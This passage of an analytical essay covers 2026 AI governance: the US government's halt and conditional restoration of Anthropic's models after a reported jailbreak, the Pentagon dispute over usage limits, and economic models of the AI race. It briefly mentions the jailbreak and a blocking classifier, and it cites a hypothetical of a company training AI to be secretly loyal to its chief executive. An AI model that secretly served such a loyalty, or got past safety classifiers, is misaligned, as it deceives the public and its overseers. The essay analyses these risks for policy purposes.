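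Anthropic's technical staff talked with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to an approved list of American organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

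*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless programming requests more often. For future models with important national security uses, Anthropic promised the government earlier access for testing, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a significant amount of compute.

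OpenAI was affected too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos partly returned. Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration first. Another person familiar with the matter called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

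### The Pentagon and the two forbidden uses

In June the government wanted a model off the market. Earlier in the year it had wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude in ways the company objected to, which was harder to get.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute over these limits. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the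 surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had plenty of other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security, by declaring it a risk to the military supply chain, or treat it as essential, by using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

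Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans, after finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic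 asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As the rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of military contracts but can't stop its contractors from using Claude for their other work.

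Anthropic's restrictions on the department's use of Claude existed only in a contract. According to Judge Lin's order, the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department was using Claude. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if officers had ignored the restrictions. Hegseth's phrase "veto power" makes Anthropic sound like a technopolar company, since deciding how an army fights is a power of states, but it overstates the control the company had.

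How much power a refusal like this gives a company depends on the alternatives. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google, Anthropic's refusal is an inconvenience, much as if a drone manufacturer declined a contract. If no other model comes close, the refusal could determine what the military can do. Hegseth evidently thought he had alternatives, though his threat to compel Anthropic suggests he didn't think they were quite as good.

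### Stopping a model and directing AI

Taken literally, the prediction that companies would set AI's course whatever Washington did proved wrong in 2026. The government overrode a leading developer about a day after Amazon's call. Bremmer and Suleyman were right that new laws take years, but Lutnick used an existing law, which Congress had passed four years before ChatGPT's release. He could act without anyone first agreeing on a definition of a dangerous model.

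Their point about understanding has held up better. The government had tested Fable before its release, yet officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, and they were still arguing with Anthropic about what it meant when they sent the directive. They had control over the model but little independent knowledge of it. Outsiders do have some knowledge, however. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

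Stopping a model is much easier than directing AI. A government can stop a model if it has a plausible legal power to do so and the company has too much to lose by defying it. Directing AI would require influencing which systems companies build, what they train them to do and who benefits. The government did not design Fable, could not have built it, and let it return with the same capabilities and a stricter filter.

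But a government can also use its power to stop companies as a bargaining tool. Anthropic gave the government early access, staff time and compute, none of which Lutnick's original directive had demanded. A company that expects to need approval will also start to design its models with the approving officials in mind, and Bove notes that Anthropic had a stock-market listing to protect. Washington could influence many decisions this way without issuing another order. So far, though, the known concessions concern security, testing and the timing of releases, and the companies still decide what to build next.

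The Pentagon dispute shows how much harder it is to make a company do something. The government wanted Anthropic to agree to two uses of Claude. By the autumn Anthropic still had not agreed, despite damage to its reputation and the loss of federal business that it valued at billions of dollars. The Defense Production Act might have let the government direct the company, but Hegseth chose to blacklist it instead. Another administration might use the Act, as might this one if a war were going badly.

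The government's power over models also has a technical limit. The Commerce Department could remove Fable in an evening because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, but it could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could spot the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report, and a letter to Anthropic had no effect on Kimi. On this point, the essay's argument about scattered power looks stronger than its argument about a few dominant firms.

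The June episode may not reassure people who worry that nobody outside AI companies can check them. A few officials made the decision in private, after hearing from the company's competitors, and published no evidence. Officials who can act this freely against a company they distrust can also choose not to act against one they like. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

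### States without AI companies of their own

This applies to the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. Most governments have no such company to give orders to. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that these countries' access to the best AI would depend on their relations with a few rich companies and states, which is close to what happened in June.

Lutnick's order treated allies and adversaries alike. Anthropic had worked with the British government's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with those in other countries. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber defences of American allies around the world. Some European lawmakers have long wanted the EU to depend less on American technology. In June, European lawmakers quoted by Sobhan described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

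These states have some power to stop a model, though no government outside the United States could have switched Fable back on. The EU can forbid a company to sell a model in Europe, and a company that wants 450 million customers will take that threat seriously. The Netherlands and Taiwan could badly damage the whole industry, because ASML's machines and TSMC's factories are so hard to replace. But cutting off chipmaking equipment would slow every company down over several years, so it is a poor way to influence one release.

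A country can gain some protection by running open-weight models on its own computers, but these models are somewhat behind the frontier, and the strongest are Chinese. Bremmer and Suleyman were therefore right that, for most of the world, the important decisions would be made elsewhere. They were less accurate about who would make them, because in June the American government overruled everyone, including Anthropic.

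### Bremmer's revision

In 2021, Bremmer sketched several ways a contest between governments and technology companies might end, from states regaining control of a divided internet to companies displacing states. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025), subtitled "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power", no longer treats governments and companies as opponents in a simple contest.

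Bremmer's main example of technopolar power comes from the war in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online by sending Starlink satellite terminals. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend the service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He refused because he feared escalation, so a private citizen made a decision that would normally belong to a president or a defence minister. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a summary of the 2025 essay, Bremmer notes that even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind.

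Governments then took back some control, with American bans on chip exports and China's crackdown on its own technology sector, and companies with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, benefited. At the same time, some technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state decided to take it over. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and received wide authority over the federal government while still running his companies. Bremmer thinks these leaders had practical as well as ideological reasons, because technologies such as AI had become too large to develop without the state's support.

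Bremmer thinks this has produced a world with two centres of power. In the United States a few technology companies and their leaders have great influence over public policy, and in China the companies serve the Communist Party. He sees the two systems growing more alike in practice, because both put power and control ahead of consent and accountability. He once asked whether states could contain the companies, and now asks whether open societies can survive the fusion of state and corporate power.

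This describes 2026 better than the 2023 essay does, but not perfectly. Bremmer feared a fusion in which technology leaders use the government for their own ends. From Anthropic's side, its treatment doesn't look like that, because the government blacklisted the company and later pulled its best product. Amazon's role fits the description a little better. Amazon called the White House, and a day later Anthropic, whose models compete with Amazon's, had lost its flagship. But as an investor in Anthropic, Amazon also stood to lose from the shutdown, and Axios found no clear explanation of why it made the call. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. The episode suggests that the line between public and private power can become hard to draw even when technology companies don't act together or want the same things from the state.

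### Could one company overpower a state?

A week before the Commerce Department's order, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how power might shift back towards the companies, and much further than Bremmer imagined. Cotra starts from the fact that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already use it to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. If AI makes fraud, propaganda or drone attacks much more effective, auditors, police forces and armies will need AI of similar quality to keep up.

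This is manageable while the leading companies are only a few months apart, as they are now. Cotra worries about what a lead of a few months will mean once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

Suppose a single number could measure a model's capability, and that this number doubles every *d* months. A company that is *L* months ahead then has a model 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's model only about 19% more capable. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 64 times. The rival is still only three months from the leader's present level, but a great deal could happen in those months.

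Cotra sees two ways the leading company could turn this into power. It could sell its AI to the government, so that the police and armed forces came to rely on a single supplier. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the state would then depend on systems that secretly served that executive. The company could instead keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

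Both depend on how fast the feedback becomes, as Cotra acknowledges. The government would also have to do nothing while it happened. The June order is some evidence that it would act, especially since the ban applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its market. But officials can only act on what they know about. Fable was on public sale, and Amazon had tested it and called the White House. If a developer kept a much stronger model in its own data centres, there might be no outside company in a position to raise the alarm. The government must also be able to enforce its orders, and Cotra thinks a company with a large enough lead could undermine that ability.

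One way to prevent this would be to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and points out that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. The second would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to have some other loyalty. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both rules.

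The rule about internal models would fit poorly with what the government did in June. If officials won't let a company sell a model because it is too dangerous, and the law won't let the company use a model it doesn't sell, then nobody can use it. That might be the right result for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it would give the company a strong reason to hide the model or understate the danger. Training a model to obey the law also gives a good deal of power to whoever makes and interprets the law, which in June was a commerce secretary relying on a doubtful reading of an export statute.

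A reader of Cotra's article, Linch, thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and decide what values the models have and when to release them. This also worried Linch, because a government could concentrate power as dangerously as a company. Such a government would also have the power to direct AI, which Washington still lacked in June.

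## Why competition pushes companies to move faster

Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to delay Meta's next AI model by a year, and no shareholder could overrule him. The 2023 essays also claim that people in his position will rarely use such power, because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Neither essay sets out the argument in full. It needs four premises:

1. Being first, or nearly first, pays far more than arriving later.
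2. Caution takes time.
3. Much of the harm from haste falls on people outside the company.
4. No company can make its rivals slow down with it.

A lag of about eight months is enough to make a model uncompetitive, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the industry in the spring of 2026. Being first may be worth less than it sounds, because no company stays first for long. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes how OpenAI lost its lead to Google after the autumn of 2025, Google lost it to Anthropic by the spring, and OpenAI then returned to near the top with a new model. Business customers have responded by avoiding long commitments to any one model. A developer therefore has to stay near the front all the time, which could be a stronger reason to hurry than a single large prize.

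Making a model safer takes time because developers have to test it, fix the problems they find and test it again. This work also uses chips and engineers that could be working on the next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind companies that put speed first. But some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes the model easier to sell, so companies do plenty of it without outside pressure.

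A harm is an externality when it falls on people other than those who cause it. If someone uses an AI model to make a sexual image of a real person without consent, the victim suffers, but the company that trained the model may never hear about it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Employees of the leading AI developers have described the difficulty of slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement they published in July that 1,386 of them have now signed, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support international work on ways of pacing the whole frontier. Fortune (2026) names Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down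 and release products later, they would look a lot like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from cooperating even when it would clearly do good.

### A prisoner's dilemma with two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can either hurry or be careful. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and the careful company gets 20. Each company that hurries also causes expected harm of 60, of which 10 falls on the company itself, 10 on its rival (because the public trusts all AI companies a little less) and 40 on everyone else.

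| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | Company 50, rival 50 | Company 10, rival 70 |
| **Company hurries** | Company 70, rival 10 | Company 30, rival 30 |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 70 by hurrying and 50 by being careful. If the rival hurries, the company earns 30 by hurrying and 10 by being careful. Hurrying pays more either way, and the rival is in the same position, so both hurry and earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the world loses 80, which doesn't affect either company's decision.

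Changing one payoff would remove the dilemma. Suppose a company that hurried while its rival was careful would lose customers, and so earn 40 instead of 70. A company whose rival is careful would then do better to be careful too. But if the rival hurries, the company still earns 30 by hurrying and only 10 by being careful. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, the companies can end up both being careful or both hurrying, depending on whether they trust each other.

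A stricter liability law could go further. If courts made each company pay for 40 of the harm it causes instead of 10, a company that hurried alone would earn 40, and if both hurried, neither would earn anything. Each company would then do better by being careful, whatever its rival did.

It is hard to tell which of these games the real companies are playing. In September 2026 the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace even if it meant less growth, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Companies in either game would do this. In a stag hunt, each company would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer everyone being cautious to everyone rushing, so they would sign the same statement while planning to break it. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*,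 thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely anyway.

Researchers have also had people play games of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a version from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so a player who always chooses unsafe development moves about 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one who always chooses safe development. Each unsafe choice also raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end.

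*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that attitudes to risk don't fully explain unsafe choices, since the same person may take more risks after a rival moves ahead. However, a chief executive with a board and billions of dollars at stake may act differently from a participant in an experiment.

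### Racing to the precipice

The best-known mathematical version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

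A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider losing as bad as a disaster. The spread of capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the most capable team is usually so far ahead that cutting corners wouldn't change who wins.

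In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The teams are alike, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

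If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*e* to it, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* and a success is worth *e* more if it is the team's own. The expected gain is therefore ε·*s*·*e*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and now runs an extra risk of ε when it does. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

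*s* = μ/(*n*·*e*),

with a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe and brings the risk with five down to 60%. Doubling μ has exactly the same effect, because only the ratio of μ to *e* matters.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A weak team that knows its own capability has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the second-place team is close behind. With μ and *e* still at 1, both formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

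Adding teams reduces the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. This is one reason not to treat the model as a simple case for fewer AI companies.

Nobody can measure μ or *e* for the real industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single race with one winner, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and the losers keep competing. Teams in the model cannot monitor a rival's precautions, punish haste or sign an agreement. They also all have the same level of enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

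The model also leaves out companies that profit from haste while outsiders bear the harm, because it assumes that a team that causes a disaster loses everything. The teams still take large risks because they also hate to lose the race.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time and money to a model of the race. In it, several companies are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Moving more slowly gives safety research more time to catch up.

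A company in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle. For a racing company, the hurdle is

*N*·*r* + κ·(*N* − 1)·π.

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting for their money. The strength of the contest, κ, is how much each month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize. The prize's share of everything the companies together stand to gain is π. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each company counts only one *N*th of the danger its own speed creates.

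With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule applied to all three, moving faster would no longer help any of them win the prize, and the hurdle would be 0.25%.

| | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
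| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The prize appears responsible for almost everything in the table because of the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If each company first has to take into account the whole danger from its own research, while the contest for the prize continues, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Gan needs both causes to explain the fastest race.

The figures also depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ to make the companies race at exactly that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but not that it is that strong. It counts the danger companies create for each other but leaves out losses to the public.

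Rivals might also slow down without any rule if they were frightened enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh find is a race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the companies hold back. At levels in between, they could do either.

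Whether companies benefit from holding back depends on how much growth they give up. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing down to match it would lower their growth by 5 percentage points a year, so both do better by holding back if racing carries a disaster rate of more than about 5% a year. One of them might still be tempted to break away, especially if it could hide a stronger model for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because the rival can't respond to a model it doesn't know about.

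This is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt that competition must end in a race, since it holds even if the companies care only about themselves, as long as they believe in the danger. A chief executive who thinks the risk is 1% a year will race even if the true figure is 20%.

### Bills that arrive before the revenue

AI developers have to order compute long before they know how much they can sell. Anthropic's commitments had reached about $895 billion by early November. But most of its customers pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors.

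Anthropic depends on future models for that growth. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

OpenAI's finances are tighter. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The revenue figure of more than $20 billion given earlier is almost certainly an annualised rate, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

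A disappointing model can be expensive, as OpenAI found in the autumn of 2026. In October the company expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The difference is about $1.7 billion a month. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, adds that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year.

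Huxiu cites the cool reception of GPT-6.2 as one of the main reasons for the two flat months, but the model came out only on 17 November, so it can't account for all of that time. The model wasn't late, but early testers complained that it was almost unusable for complicated work, and Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had a lot to do to make it easier to work with. Financial pressure gives a company a reason to release a good model soon, but a rushed model may not be good. Another month of improvement might have earned OpenAI more than the early release did.

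A company that orders too little compute also loses customers. According to a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Anthropic ordered less than OpenAI at first and then couldn't keep up with demand in early 2026. It later signed large contracts, including one with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Amodei has called deciding how much to order a "hellish demand prediction problem". A company that orders too much has to find new customers quickly to pay for it. A price war would make that harder, and by the summer Altman was reportedly considering "drastically" lower prices.

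Data centres give companies less reason to hurry than one might expect, because when compute is scarce, companies can keep their chips busy without training better models. According to Second Thoughts, compute was so scarce in the spring that rents for four-year-old Nvidia chips were rising. A developer with spare chips could have used them to serve its existing models. This would change if demand fell. Idle chips would be ruinous after Big Tech's $700 billion of planned spending in 2026, so the owners would need new products to put them to use.

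### Shareholders and staff

Share prices also give people outside the AI companies a reason to oppose a slowdown. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on investors' expectations for AI, and a record one-third of the country's wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A slowdown could hurt even people who have never used a chatbot, and they would complain to politicians.

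It is less clear how much pressure shareholders put on the executives directly. When Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, asked about its revenue, Altman offered to find a buyer for his shares. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and still sold every share it offered. Executives can treat investors this way while money is plentiful, but OpenAI may find it harder after cutting its funding target.

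Staff are harder to ignore, because they can leave at once and a rival will usually hire them. Success brings in money, customers and talented people, which lead to more success, and Second Thoughts describes this loop as the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic stayed ahead for so long. The loop can also reverse. Several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if they had to use Google's own coding tools instead of Anthropic's. A company that deliberately released weaker models might also lose staff.

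Some staff leave for the opposite reason. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought his company and OpenAI were racing to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The threat of resignations could therefore slow a company down if enough of its researchers agreed with him, though most of their alternative employers are in the same race.

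### AI that speeds up AI research

Being ahead could become much more valuable if AI takes over the work of improving AI. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. For part of that spring, only Anthropic's own engineers could use its best model for ordinary programming. A company in this position has a better research tool than its rivals, which may help it build its next model sooner. Cotra's calculation in the previous section shows how a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

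As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves itself, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On his reading, Anthropic also won't slow its research alone, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

There isn't much evidence so far that a lead in AI helps a company pull further ahead. Second Thoughts points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of their competitors before AI tools were good enough to make much difference, and the leader has changed since. But companies act on what they expect, so if two of them believe that the first to automate research will win everything, both will hurry, even if the advantage turns out to be modest.

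### Would customers and courts punish haste?

An obvious objection is that unsafe products are bad for business. A developer whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose that customer. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors that a serious failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among corporate customers. The damage would be especially severe for Anthropic, which has made safety central to its brand.

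The threat of losing customers works well against harms that customers notice and can trace. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that can leave at short notice, so it has a strong reason to keep their data safe. The threat works less well when the victim is someone else. A bank that uses a model to write software may be satisfied with it while criminals use the same model to break into hospitals.

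Liability is supposed to cover such cases by making the company pay, but the victims first have to find out which model was involved and persuade a court that its developer was at fault. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the largest disasters would bankrupt it long before it covered the damage. In the payoff table, liability had to shift 30 of the 40 points of public harm onto the company to make caution the better choice with some room to spare. A law that shifted only 5 would have left both companies in the same dilemma.

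Copying is another reason to doubt that moving faster is profitable. If rivals can copy a new model cheaply, the leader gains less from spending billions to be first. Second Thoughts describes Chinese developers using American models to generate training data and concentrating on areas where American models have already succeeded. In Gan's model, complete and immediate copying ends the race. If every company published its findings on the day it made them, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule.

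In practice, copying takes months, and the leader makes much of its money during that time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new capability falls fastest just after it appears. A developer can therefore expect its current model to become cheap soon, which gives it a strong incentive to release the next one before the price falls, so quick but imperfect copying may speed the leaders up.

### Would a monopolist be slower?

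Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes companies innovate more. Joseph Schumpeter thought large companies with market power had an advantage, because they could afford research and keep the profits from it. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out a reason monopolists might innovate less. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its present product and would earn 150 from a better one. The invention is worth only 50 to it, because the new product replaces the old. A newcomer could gain far more because it has no existing profits to lose.

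Later economists noticed that this changes when the newcomer is a real threat. If the newcomer would otherwise launch the better product and leave the monopolist with 20, launching it first is worth 130 to the monopolist. A single dominant AI company would therefore have little reason to rush only if it felt safe from new competitors, but the largest technology companies and a few billionaires could still afford to enter the market.

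Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported in 2005 that innovation among British companies from 1973 to 1994 increased with competition up to a certain level and then declined. They argued that closely matched companies innovate to get ahead of each other, while companies far behind in a very competitive market expect too little profit to try to catch up. Frontier AI, with its similar models and short leads, looks more like the first case. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant laboratory could slow the spread of AI through the economy.

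This research supports the claim that competition makes companies move faster, though it measures patents in ordinary industries, and most of the economists involved would welcome the result. It offers little evidence about safety. Competing companies might also innovate in safety if enough customers paid for it. The case against the AI race also requires the claim that companies invest too little in safety, and whether they do depends mainly on how much of the harm falls on outsiders.

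### China and the belief in a mission

Companies often justify hurrying on grounds unrelated to profit, arguing that China will take the lead if American developers slow down. The White House shares this worry, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists it with competition and profit among the obstacles to a slower pace. Rivalry between the two countries would continue even if the American industry were a single non-profit laboratory. A rule that bound every American company would solve the commercial problem between them but not the rivalry with China.

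The risk that China catches up if American developers slow down depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose the lead is eight months and American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 16 months. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese progress might slow too, because it relies partly on American models and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. That would give the Americans more time.

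Axios reports the opposite concern, that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. Their developers might also invest more if American development slowed. On these figures, the China argument is a fairly good reason not to stop for several years unless China stops too, but a poor reason not to delay a particular model by two months for more tests. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic race so hard against each other, when each is much closer to the other than to any Chinese company.

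Some developers also hurry because they believe in their work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public purpose as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. People who think AI will cure diseases believe that delay harms patients. People who think AI could be catastrophic may want the most careful company to lead so that it can do safety research on the best models and influence other developers.

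Such beliefs can make a company more willing to accept limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But the same beliefs can also make the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a company that wants only money has moderate enmity, because it can survive a rival's success and perhaps even profit from it. A company convinced that its rivals would misuse the technology has an enmity close to 1. With two teams and μ = 1, increasing the enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, even if both teams have good intentions.

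## What companies have done under competitive pressure

Outsiders can often see that an AI company tested a new model for less time than the last one, but rarely why. The company may have feared that a rival would launch first. It may also have had better tests, felt more confident about the model or made a mistake, any of which could happen without competition.

The most convincing evidence that competition made a company move sooner would be a document from the time in which its leaders wrote that they would have waited if a competitor hadn't been so close. Companies seldom let outsiders see such documents. It is almost as convincing when a company holds a product back, then launches it after a rival releases something similar, without having learned anything new about the product's safety. An accident is much weaker evidence, because careless companies have accidents even without competitors.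 Evidence that companies can resist the pressure would be a company accepting an expensive delay while its rivals carried on.

### The rush to release chatbots

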